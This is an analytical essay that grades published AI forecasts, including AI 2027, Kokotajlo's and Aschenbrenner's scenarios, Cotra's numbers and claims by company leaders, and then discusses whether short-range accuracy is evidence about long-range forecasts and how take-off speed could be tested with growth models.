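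Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 on pace. The scenario described AI agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly told an interviewer that the models were "amazing" but still needed a lot of work (Fortune, 2025). Other predictions were easy, such as the account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification, which the authors admit was already true at publication. They also overestimated the leading company's advantage over its competitors, putting it at three to nine months when it was two months at most.

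The predictions for mid-2026 did worse. In the scenario, China centralises its AI companies, which hasn't happened, and the leading company is secure against organised criminals and disloyal staff, a standard the group thinks Anthropic and OpenAI don't meet. But the scenario's estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the American ones was close to the real gap of about seven months.

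An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. About a year after publication, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as untestable so far. The 27 that were at least on track make up 51% of all the predictions, but 87% of the 31 with a clear status. Some of the predictions that were ahead of schedule concerned security. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, which AI does in early 2027 in the scenario.

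### The dispute over research speed-up

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. It argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, and that item was at 17%. The objection is serious because the scenario's later events all depend on AI improving AI.

Kokotajlo replied that the group had started from too high an estimate. When they wrote *AI 2027*, METR hadn't yet published a trial in which programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The group later lowered its estimate for early 2025, so its new estimate for the end of the year was about equal to its old one for the start. In Kokotajlo's account, the increase was roughly as fast as expected but began from a lower level.

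The reply is fair about growth, but progress that starts from a lower level and grows at the same rate still reaches any given level later. Progress on this item was therefore behind the scenario's schedule even if the scenario's growth rate was right. The item is also hard to measure. A later METR study found that AI sped up programmers' work by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, while Anthropic's staff put the factor at about 4 in an April survey. In November Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI's acceleration of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario, so the item that lagged most in February may now be ahead of schedule.

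The slow start had meanwhile led the group to postpone its forecasts. In January, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Lifland wrote in August that he was glad to have overruled the original model's date for a superhuman coder, December 2028, and chosen 2030 instead. Three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that proves right, the group's original scenario will have been more accurate than its revisions.

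### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded its 35 predictions for the first three years:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% to 50% and then 44% as the forecasts reached further ahead, which is to be expected. According to the evaluation, Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions were three technical and commercial ones: that AI revenue would repay training costs within a year or so, that the models of 2024 wouldn't be much bigger than those of 2023, and that the largest training run by then would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

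Kokotajlo's essay was less accurate about society. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who missed the publication date could mistake the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. One garbled detail was the date of American export controls on chips. Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), and has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

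Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The essay predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI arms race between the United States and China. Its claims about inputs have held up best. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year, roughly as it predicted, and investment has grown faster than it predicted. In March 2026 the most generous estimate of the industry's revenue was about $60 billion a year, below the essay's figure of roughly $100 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July.

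The clearest miss concerns open models. Aschenbrenner expected them to fade as American companies came to depend on secret methods, but the best open models have stayed within months of the leaders. In October the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release its weights. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that the model scored 55 on a widely used index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. The top model was still closed, but the essay's case for guarding AI secrets requires a lasting lead, and a lead of a few months gives the United States little time.

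The political claims are mostly unresolved. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and it hasn't yet. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026), in which Anthropic's Claude did most of the checking, at first included little about the race with China, until readers pointed out that it was central to Aschenbrenner's essay. One reader noted that Beijing had been discouraging or delaying imports of Nvidia chips to help its own manufacturer, Huawei, which a government racing to build AGI first would be unlikely to do.

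### Cotra's numbers for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are easier to score because she published medians and ranges. By March, she thought her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026 was much too conservative. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail at 24-hour tasks half the time after ten more months of progress.

Her error came from staying close to the doubling rate since 2019. Growing from Opus 4.5's 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026 takes about 2.3 doublings, or one every 5.8 months after Opus 4.5's release. Doubling every four months, which fits the 2025 models better, would have produced about 48 hours, above her 80th percentile of 40. She had seen that growth might have sped up, but she only raised her central estimate slightly when she should also have widened her range.

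METR's November result was about 40 hours. If that is comparable despite the new tasks, the outcome so far is 1.7 times her January median and at her 80th percentile, which is ordinary for a forecast with a range.

She had made the opposite error the year before. In December 2024 she overestimated nearly every benchmark score for the end of 2025, except on FrontierMath. But she underestimated the combined revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which she expected to reach about $17 billion and which reached $30.5 billion. For December 2026 she forecast a median of $110 billion, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion. Two of the three companies together had nearly reached that median by July, so it will probably be too low again, though the result may still fall within her range.

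Cotra's list of tasks for 2026 paired an easy task with a hard one in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easy task and a 20% chance of managing each hard one, according to her August review, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easy tasks and one of the hard ones. There are only ten forecasts, and they all depend on the same models, so they can't show much more than that she wasn't wildly wrong.

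### What company leaders said

Company leaders have an obvious interest in making AI sound imminent. They also know about models that outsiders haven't seen. This table includes dated claims by current and former leaders and two prominent researchers:

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists, so people should stop training them | 2021 | more radiologists than before |
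| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | mostly false |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | AI agents will join the workforce | end of 2025 | missed, except perhaps in programming |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | about a year late at Anthropic |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians are likely | July 2026 | roughly on time |
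| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025 | AI will work alone for a full eight-hour day | mid-2026 | early, by METR's measure |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence will arrive this year or, "for sure", next year | end of 2026 | not by early December |

*2025 in AI predictions* (Taylor, 2025) and AI Forecast Ledger both mark Amodei's claim as false, which it was in September 2025. But it may since have come true at Anthropic. According to AI Forecast Ledger, the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Even if people had written all of May's changes by hand and kept up that rate, they would have written only about 8% of September's. This estimate counts changes rather than lines of code, and one AI company is hardly typical. Still, what Amodei expected within six months seems to have happened at Anthropic within 18.

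That matches Todd's rule of six to 18 months. So does Schmidt's forecast: he predicted AI mathematicians within a year, and AI solved a Millennium Prize problem after 14 months. Schrittwieser's date was even a little late, if a 12-hour time horizon in February counts as a full day's work. The rule seems sound for short-term forecasts of what AI can do.

Todd's rule is loose, though, because it allows a promised event to take three times as long as predicted. Something promised in six months could arrive a year late, but AGI could arrive several years after the dates company leaders have given. In early 2025 Anthropic expected AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, about two years away. Tripling that time would put it in 2031. Musk's 2024 claim also fits the rule for now, since tripling the time he allowed gives a date of 2027 or later.

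Claims about jobs have done worse. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. AI Forecast Ledger grades Hinton on that number, which is a little harsh, because his reasoning was about AI's accuracy, and hospitals can employ more radiologists even if AI reads scans well. But his advice to stop training radiologists was plainly wrong. Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going* reports that Altman has since admitted he may have overestimated how fast AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs. AI agents did gain users in programming, where Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025, but general-purpose assistants struggled to attract them.

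The leaders' predicted dates sometimes move earlier. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI in five to ten years. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three, which makes the near end of his range a year or two earlier.

### What the sceptics said

Taylor collected 12 predictions about 2025 and graded one as correct, one as partly correct and ten as false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI progress. Gary Marcus made the correct one, that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor warns that people who make striking short-range predictions tend to be enthusiasts, so the sample is biased in sceptics' favour. Short-range predictions are also easier for sceptics, since most dramatic events don't happen in any given year.

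Sceptics did much worse in 2026. Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, which came true within months of its deadline. Ge, Bastani and Bastani's forecast that time horizons would plateau failed almost as soon as they published it. Taylor had also been too sceptical in 2023, expecting AI in 2025 to still fail some word puzzles that people find easy. The State of AI Report calls its forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off its worst recent miss.

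A scorecard can fail to distinguish a forecast that was too early from one that was simply wrong. One enthusiast in Taylor's collection gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That was a miss, but AI solved one nine months after the deadline. The median AI researcher expected this in about 2054. That forecast was off by 28 years, but it would not have been recorded as a miss in 2025.

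The broadest sceptical claims haven't been settled. Karpathy thinks AGI is about a decade away, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, puts it decades away. Nobody can count either forecast as a success before the 2030s. The claim that AI won't substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027 has a nearer deadline. Anthropic's twelvefold increase in code changes is evidence against it, but more changes don't necessarily mean that projects finish sooner.

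### Errors in different directions

The State of AI Report has a long enough record to compare subjects. It gives these scores for its forecasts from 2018 to 2024, counting a partial hit as half:

| Subject | Forecasts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Industry (products, adoption, company behaviour) | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
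| Investment | 4 | 38% |

The 26 forecasts about industry and research score 67% together, while the 16 about hardware, geopolitics and investment score 41%. The report attributes many of its misses to timing. For example, in 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It graded that a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The good score on policy suggests that politics isn't always harder to forecast than technology, but there are so few forecasts that turning one miss into a hit would raise the geopolitics score from 38% to 63%.

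Across the other forecasters, the direction of the error depends on the subject:

| Forecast | AI's abilities | Revenue | Social and political effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | mostly right | mostly right | too much propaganda |
| *Situational Awareness* | on track, with AGI still open | somewhat too high | wrong about open models |
| *AI 2027* | somewhat too fast | too low | too much public attention and Chinese centralisation |
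| Cotra for 2025 | mostly too fast | much too low | too much public attention |
| Cotra for 2026 | too slow, but within her range | probably too low | still open |
| Company leaders | often early, by up to a year or so | not scored | job losses too soon |

Forecasters mostly expected too little AI revenue and too much social change. The readers whose 2025 forecasts Epoch AI analysed also made both errors. One likely reason is that they extended the revenue trend too cautiously, while public concern and propaganda had no clear trend to extend. Selling AI to companies was also much quicker than changing what voters worry about or how many people an employer needs.

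Forecasts of AI's abilities erred in both directions, even when the same person made them. Cotra was too optimistic about 2025, then too cautious about 2026, so a reader can't correct her forecasts by always adding or subtracting a year. The revenue errors are more consistent, but they provide little more evidence than a single error would, because they all come from one boom and mostly from two companies.

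## Whether short-range accuracy is evidence about long-range forecasts

Someone's accuracy about AI in 2026 is a reason to trust their forecast for 2035 only if they were right through skill rather than luck. The skill must also work over nine years as well as over one, and AI in the 2030s must still depend on the things they understood in 2026.

### Luck among many forecasters

Suppose 200 people guess the answers to ten independent yes-or-no questions with even odds. Each has an 11 in 1,024 chance of getting at least nine right, because there is one way to get all ten and ten ways to miss exactly one. On average, about two of the 200 will get at least nine right, and there is an 18% chance that somebody gets all ten.

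Now suppose that five of the 200 have real skill and answer each question correctly 80% of the time. Each of them has a 38% chance of getting at least nine right. On average, about two skilled people and two lucky guessers will do so, which means that a person with such a score has a roughly even chance of being skilled, compared with 2.5% for someone picked at random. If that person also gets at least nine right on a second set of ten, the chance rises to 97%.

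This works only if the questions are independent. If all ten depend on whether AI progress speeds up, and each guesser answers "fast" or "slow" throughout, about 100 people will get all ten right.

The Prediction Archive uses AI to collect and grade tens of thousands of public predictions. It ranks people by the Wilson score, which is roughly the lowest success rate that is still plausible given how many predictions someone has made (Tabarrok 2026, *The Prediction Archive*). The economist Alex Tabarrok recently ranked first, ahead of Bryan Caplan, another economist, who was more accurate but had made fewer predictions. Tabarrok reasonably expects his rank to fall as the archive grows.

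Luck can't explain all forecasting success. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. At fair odds, the chance of multiplying money that much is at most 1 in 57,000, whatever the bets. Among a million gamblers, about 17 might do this by luck, but far fewer people build forecasting systems. *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that about 3% of traders account for the accuracy of Polymarket's prices. So people can identify skill when there are enough bets to examine, but forecasters of AI have seldom made enough.

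### How accuracy falls with distance

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the idea of superforecasters, has studied long-range forecasts for decades. Sempere quotes a 2015 passage in which Tetlock wrote that experts' accuracy in his early research "declined toward chance five years out". Tetlock saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious things and lucky hits.

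A later study by Tetlock and colleagues (2023) was more encouraging. In 1988 and 1997 they had asked people how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, or to have their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Sempere reports that the experts' Brier score at 25 years was 0.07, and calls this not terrible. But such events are rare, and if one in 13 happened, someone who gave every event a 1 in 13 chance would also score 0.07.

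The comparison between subjects is more informative than the score. At short range, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in borders, and accuracy fell faster at longer ranges for borders. This is some evidence that knowledge which helps over five years still helps over 25. However, Tetlock chose these variables because they change slowly, and AI does not change slowly.

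There is little other evidence from such long periods. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to grade.

Far more data exists for shorter periods. In a 2026 PNAS study, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subjects and periods from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes their main result, that events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time. According to *The knowability of the future*, a preprint of the study, the forecasts became well calibrated early, while information was still scarce.

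Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge of the future, however. Suppose a crowd gives each of 100 events either a 90% or a 10% chance one year ahead, and is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.09. Ten years ahead, the same crowd might give every event a 50% chance and still be perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, but its score would worsen to 0.25 and its forecasts would be useless. A crowd can stay calibrated as it knows less by moving its forecasts towards the usual frequency of such events, but AGI has no usual frequency.

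Most of the evidence is also probably about the near future, since *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that sports dominate trading on Kalshi, and sports bets usually settle quickly. The errors also differ by subject, which the overall result doesn't show. *A Study from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports that the forecasts were systematically too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

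### Habits that stop working

Expecting little to change is a good habit for one-year questions. Sempere warns that it may be a bad one for forecasts over decades, and that forecasters who picked it up from experience may not notice they are relying on it.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a terrible pandemic each year. Julia forecasts 2% every year and Ivan forecasts 0%. There is a 60% chance that 25 years pass without a pandemic, in which case Ivan will have a perfect record and a better score than Julia. A tournament held over those years would probably select the forecaster who was wrong about the most important thing. AI forecasters face a similar problem if AI progress is steady for years and then accelerates sharply.

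The Forecasting Research Institute made a more direct check using the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions that had resolved, and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. On average, the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried about these risks than the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

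This result is limited evidence about long-range accuracy. The institute compared short-range accuracy with long-range beliefs, because nobody will know for decades whose beliefs were accurate. With only 38 resolved questions, the scores also contained a lot of luck, which pushes a correlation towards zero. If skill had a correlation of 0.5 with low estimates of risk, but only a tenth of the variation in scores reflected skill, the correlation between scores and low estimates would be 0.5 × √0.1, or about 0.16. A study of 169 people could easily miss a correlation that small.

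Still, a reader can't use these scores to decide whom to believe about 2100. The forecast can also depend on which group of good forecasters the reader consults. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, which expected more dramatic change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, when the institute hopes to find out whether the forecasters who did well over the first three years also did well over eight years.

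### Putting a model on trial

A good record is easier to interpret when it belongs to an explicit model. The model's forecasts follow from stated assumptions, so a bad miss means at least one of them is probably wrong. The AI Futures Project inferred a speed-up in November that even the most aggressive version of its model had given less than a 4% chance. This was evidence against the model, and the group shortened its forecasts. An expert who had said only that AGI was "fairly close" would have had no specific prediction to check against the same news.

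Trusting a person means trusting habits that nobody has written down, though some clues can help in judging them. Sempere quotes a review of futurists' predictions by the programmer Dan Luu, who found that the more accurate futurists knew their subjects deeply and tended to learn from past errors. The less accurate ones applied a few big ideas to everything and often used a handful of successes to promote their next predictions.

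A model that has been accurate so far has usually been tested over only a short period. Suppose a model predicts that the time horizon of the best AI will double every six months, and over the next year the measured horizon doubles twice, from 10 hours to 40. Because the measurements are imprecise, the true growth could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 doublings. The model predicts ten more doublings in the next five years, but they would take 4 years at the fastest of these rates and 6.7 years at the slowest.

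That range is tolerable, but it assumes the trend continues. Ten doublings would take the horizon from 40 hours to 40,960 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. Success on tasks of up to a week is weak evidence about success on projects that long.

There is a simple way to estimate how long a trend might last. Suppose that it has the same chance of surviving each doubling, that we don't know this chance, and that at first we think every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. After the trend has survived n doublings, the probability that it survives m more is

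(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

| Doublings survived | Survives two more | Survives ten more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 23% |
| 5 | 75% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 52% |
| 20 | 91% | 68% |

A model that has correctly predicted two doublings deserves some trust over the next two doublings, but not much over the next ten. This assumes no knowledge of what causes the trend. Someone who knows that the trend depends on data centres already under construction can be more confident about the next two years, and someone who knows that it needs spending to grow fivefold a year can be confident that it will end. A trend can also speed up, as METR's did in 2024.

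A model that keeps missing in the same direction can also be useful. If its errors were random, the chance of its forecasts being too low five years in a row would be only 1 in 32. Five such misses would suggest that its growth rate is too low, and checking its assumptions could show why.

For example, Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the answers of superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with the values Epoch AI used in a model of AI timelines. The last two columns below are rough calculations from the middle of each range.

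| Input | Superforecasters | Epoch AI | Superforecasters, after five years | Epoch AI, after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training spending | 6.4–11% a year | 34–91% a year | 1.5 times | 11 times |
| Better algorithms, in powers of ten | 0.09–0.20 a year | 0.21–0.65 a year | 5 times | 140 times |

Multiplying growth in spending by growth in algorithmic efficiency gives about 8-fold growth on the superforecasters' numbers and 1,600-fold on Epoch's. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, which is far above the superforecasters' range. Anyone who expected so little growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency would have underestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, however carefully they had thought about each one.

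### Why good forecasters have underestimated AI

In November 2026 Alexander called AI a "forecasting anomaly". He said that techniques that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI, and that every year the top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the pace of progress.

He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem, and there is a good argument for their view. Many AI questions depend on the same causes, so a long list of failed forecasts may be one mistake about the pace of progress since 2024, repeated many times. Because people forecast many fields, at least one was likely to have a run like this by chance.

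If there was only one mistake, it should have disappeared once people noticed it. That apparently happened for Todd, who says he had corrected his two main errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The errors were expecting a partial return to the slower trend and misreading percentage scores.

Other forecasters kept making the error. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was still too cautious about time horizons in spring 2026, when the faster trend was more than a year old. The surprise in mathematics that followed may have been a separate mistake. Bad luck alone wouldn't usually produce two or three large mistakes in the same direction, but they are much weaker evidence than the dozens of individual misses suggest. Forecasters haven't always underestimated progress. The AI Digest's readers predicted several 2025 benchmark scores well,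 and Cotra mostly expected too much.

The kind of question being forecast may explain part of the anomaly. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* describes a study of American football, baseball and film revenues, in which prediction markets did only slightly better than polls or a very simple statistical model. Most of what decides a game between two good teams can't be known beforehand. If the better team has a 60% chance of winning, the best possible forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. People do well on such questions mainly by avoiding overconfidence.

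Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that a question about AGI's effect on the economy could be the opposite of a sports game, because someone who understood AI and economics well enough could know almost everything about the answer. If that is right, caution reduces accuracy more on AI questions, and a forecaster who is excellent at elections may lack the knowledge these questions require. This would explain why the same people can do well elsewhere and badly on AI, even if AI progress is predictable.

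### AI systems as forecasters of AI

AI systems could in principle avoid these human errors, and they have become very good at ordinary forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in August. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were probably level with skilled humans on its test, ForecastBench. Only a year before, de Neufville had written that they couldn't compete.

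The comparison with humans has weaknesses. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch says that the superforecasters' results on ForecastBench are two years old and come from different questions. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that when Metaculus gave both the same questions, its best human forecasters were still ahead of every individual AI system in May. But by November, Alexander judged that AI systems equalled or beat the top humans on traditional questions.

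Whether the systems forecast independently matters more for AI timelines. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that when researchers showed market prices to an older model, GPT-4.5, its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In a *Financial Times* test on American interest rates, an AI system did as well as the market, but its explanation for one forecast showed that it had relied heavily on market information.

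An AI system that copies the market's forecasts will also copy its errors. If people underestimate AI and AI systems learn their probabilities from people, then the two agreeing that an event has a 5% chance does not amount to two independent opinions. AI forecasts would be more independent if the systems were not shown market prices or human forecasts, though they would still have learned from what people wrote.

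AI systems have the advantage of answering thousands of questions quickly, so their developers can measure and remove a consistent bias. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes such statistical corrections. Doing the same for forecasts of AI progress is much harder because there are few independent results to learn from.

### Correcting for past errors

If forecasters have underestimated AI for years, it is tempting to raise every new forecast by the size of the average miss. That is usually too much, because part of the average miss is luck. A standard method is to correct by only a fraction of it:

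fraction = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the size of lasting bias we expected before seeing the record, σ is how far chance typically moves one result, and n is the number of independent results. Suppose a panel's forecasts of time horizons have been too low by one doubling on average, τ is half a doubling, and σ is one doubling. If the record has 20 independent results, we should raise the next forecast by 0.83 doublings. If the 20 results are correlated and carry only as much information as three independent ones, we should raise it by 0.43, and if they all reflect one surprise, by 0.2.

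The choice of past forecasts can change even the direction of the correction. When Alexander graded the 2016 survey of AI researchers in 2023, he judged their forecasts "just right" overall, which would suggest no correction. Four of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026 named too early a date, which would suggest expecting AI later. In the PNAS study, crowds overestimated the chance of technological events, which would also suggest lowering probabilities. Forecasts of whether a company will launch a product on time may well have a different bias from forecasts of benchmark scores. The correction should come from the forecasts most similar to the one being corrected, but the more similar they have to be, the fewer there are.

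A simple rule, such as adding last year's miss to the new forecast, can also make forecasts worse, as it would have for Cotra's 2026 forecasts. Forecasters sometimes correct themselves, as superforecasters have since 2022, so a reader who adjusts for their old errors may be correcting for them twice.

Correcting a known cause of error is safer. If a panel extrapolates benchmark scores in percentage points, its forecasts can be redone in logits, which will change some of them a lot and others hardly at all. This correction can also be checked, because if the scale was the problem, the largest errors should be on tests where scores were still low.

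Correcting a long-range forecast also requires an assumption about how much progress remains. The expert panel's median date for AGI is 2050, 24 years away. If AI is progressing one and a half times as fast as the panel assumed, the same amount of progress takes 16 years, which gives 2042. But 2050 could still be right if AGI requires more progress than the panel thought. The panel's misses on benchmarks are evidence only about speed. They justify giving more probability to dates before 2050, but moving the whole forecast eight years earlier assumes that the panel correctly judged how much progress AGI requires.

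## Testing a take-off forecast before take-off

Nobody can score a forecast of take-off speed until take-off is over. But people who disagree about take-off often also disagree about the years before it. In late 2026, researchers published new measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Whether these measurements favour a fast take-off depends partly on the definition of "fast".

### One history, two verdicts

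World output grows about 3% a year, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. In Christiano's slow take-off, output doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts quotes him as adding that an eight-year doubling would similarly come before a two-year one. Davidson instead measures take-off speed by the years AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, and the AI Futures Project measures it by the years from automated coding to superintelligence.

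These definitions can give opposite answers about the same events, as two imaginary histories show:

| | Factories lag behind software | Laws keep AI out of most jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | end of 2026 | end of 2026 |
| AI automates coding | end of 2027 | end of 2028 |
| AI could automate all cognitive tasks | end of 2028 | end of 2036 |
| Superintelligence | mid-2029 | end of 2038 |
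| World output doubles within four years | 2031–2034 | not before 2039 |
| World output doubles within one year | 2037 | 2039 |
| Take-off by Davidson's measure | 2 years | 10 years |
| Take-off by the AI Futures Project's measure | 1.5 years | 10 years |
| Take-off by Christiano's | slow | fast |

In the left-hand history, superintelligence arrives before anyone has built the robots and power stations it needs, so the economy takes years to respond. In the right-hand history, AI improves slowly, and the law bars almost everyone from using it until governments change it in 2039.

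Christiano's definition is the easiest to check against official statistics. To see what to look for, suppose AI can fully replace people, human output stays at 1, and AI's output grows by a constant factor each year. Total output is the sum of the two.

| Yearly growth in AI's output | AI's output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Take-off |
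|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 | 2.9 times | slow |
| 3 times | 1 | 2.0 times | borderline |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 1.5 times | fast |

So the verdict depends on whether AI's output is more than tripling each year when it becomes comparable with everything people produce. The leading AI companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, but it is still about a thousandth of world output, and growth usually slows as an industry gets larger. The definition also gives poor warning, because in the left-hand history superintelligence has existed for more than five years before anyone can settle the question from the statistics.

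### When growth feeds on itself

Many arguments for a fast take-off rest on a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the work of improving AI. A simple model of the loop is

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k sets the overall pace, and r sets how strongly current AI helps build later AI. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k·A^(r−1). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1) and the time until the next doubling by 2^(1−r).

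| r | First four doublings, in months | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7, 7.8, 8.6, 9.6 | growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | exponential growth |
| 1.15 | 7, 6.3, 5.7, 5.1 | infinitely many doublings within about 70 months |
| 2 | 7, 3.5, 1.8, 0.9 | infinitely many doublings within 14 months |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so if r is above 1 the equation must stop holding at some point. Take-off depends on how far AI gets before then.

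Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Each stage can weaken the loop. Suppose a doubling of capability doubles the supply of labour, but the number of chips for experiments stays the same, so total effort rises only 1.5 times. Suppose also that the easy ideas are running out, and the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much effort as the last. The next doubling will then take 1.4/1.5, or 93%, as long as the last, and r is about 1.1. If total effort had risen only 1.3 times because of the chip shortage, the next doubling would have taken 8% longer than the last, and r would be about 0.9. Growth keeps accelerating in the first case and fades in the second, but the difference between 1.5 and 1.3 is hard to measure even inside an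 AI company.

### Why the early doublings look exponential

Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first three take 7, 6.3 and 5.7 months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70, months. A forecaster who fits an exponential curve to the first three doublings, after 19 months, would get a doubling time of 6.3 months.

| Month | Accelerating growth | Fitted exponential |
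|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 19 | 8 | 8 |
| 29 | 32 | 23 |
| 37 | 128 | 55 |
| 46 | 1,024 | 148 |

The curves stay within 9% of each other for the first 19 months, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's time horizons. They don't differ by a factor of two until about month 35, halfway to the end. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record of predicting AI progress with an exponential curve and still have no evidence against a runaway feedback loop.

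Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and read a single jump in the pace of progress as the start of a curve that keeps steepening. Epoch AI tested several kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability, including hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity in a finite time, as growth does when r is above 1. On three of the measures, two straight trends fitted best, with the faster one starting around the time companies introduced reasoning models in 2024. On the fourth, an index made from a programming test called WeirdML V2, a single straight trend fitted best. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which may explain why recent training hadn't helped as much. We would expect a new training method to change the slope once, whereas a feedback loop should keep changing it.

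### What could end the acceleration

Training time may limit how fast capability can double. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. In the example above, each doubling takes less than three months from about month 43. If each doubling needed a new run of that size, growth would stop accelerating at that point, after capability had risen about 500-fold. Developers might get around this limit by improving a model without retraining it from scratch, and a 500-fold rise would already be more than enough for many purposes.

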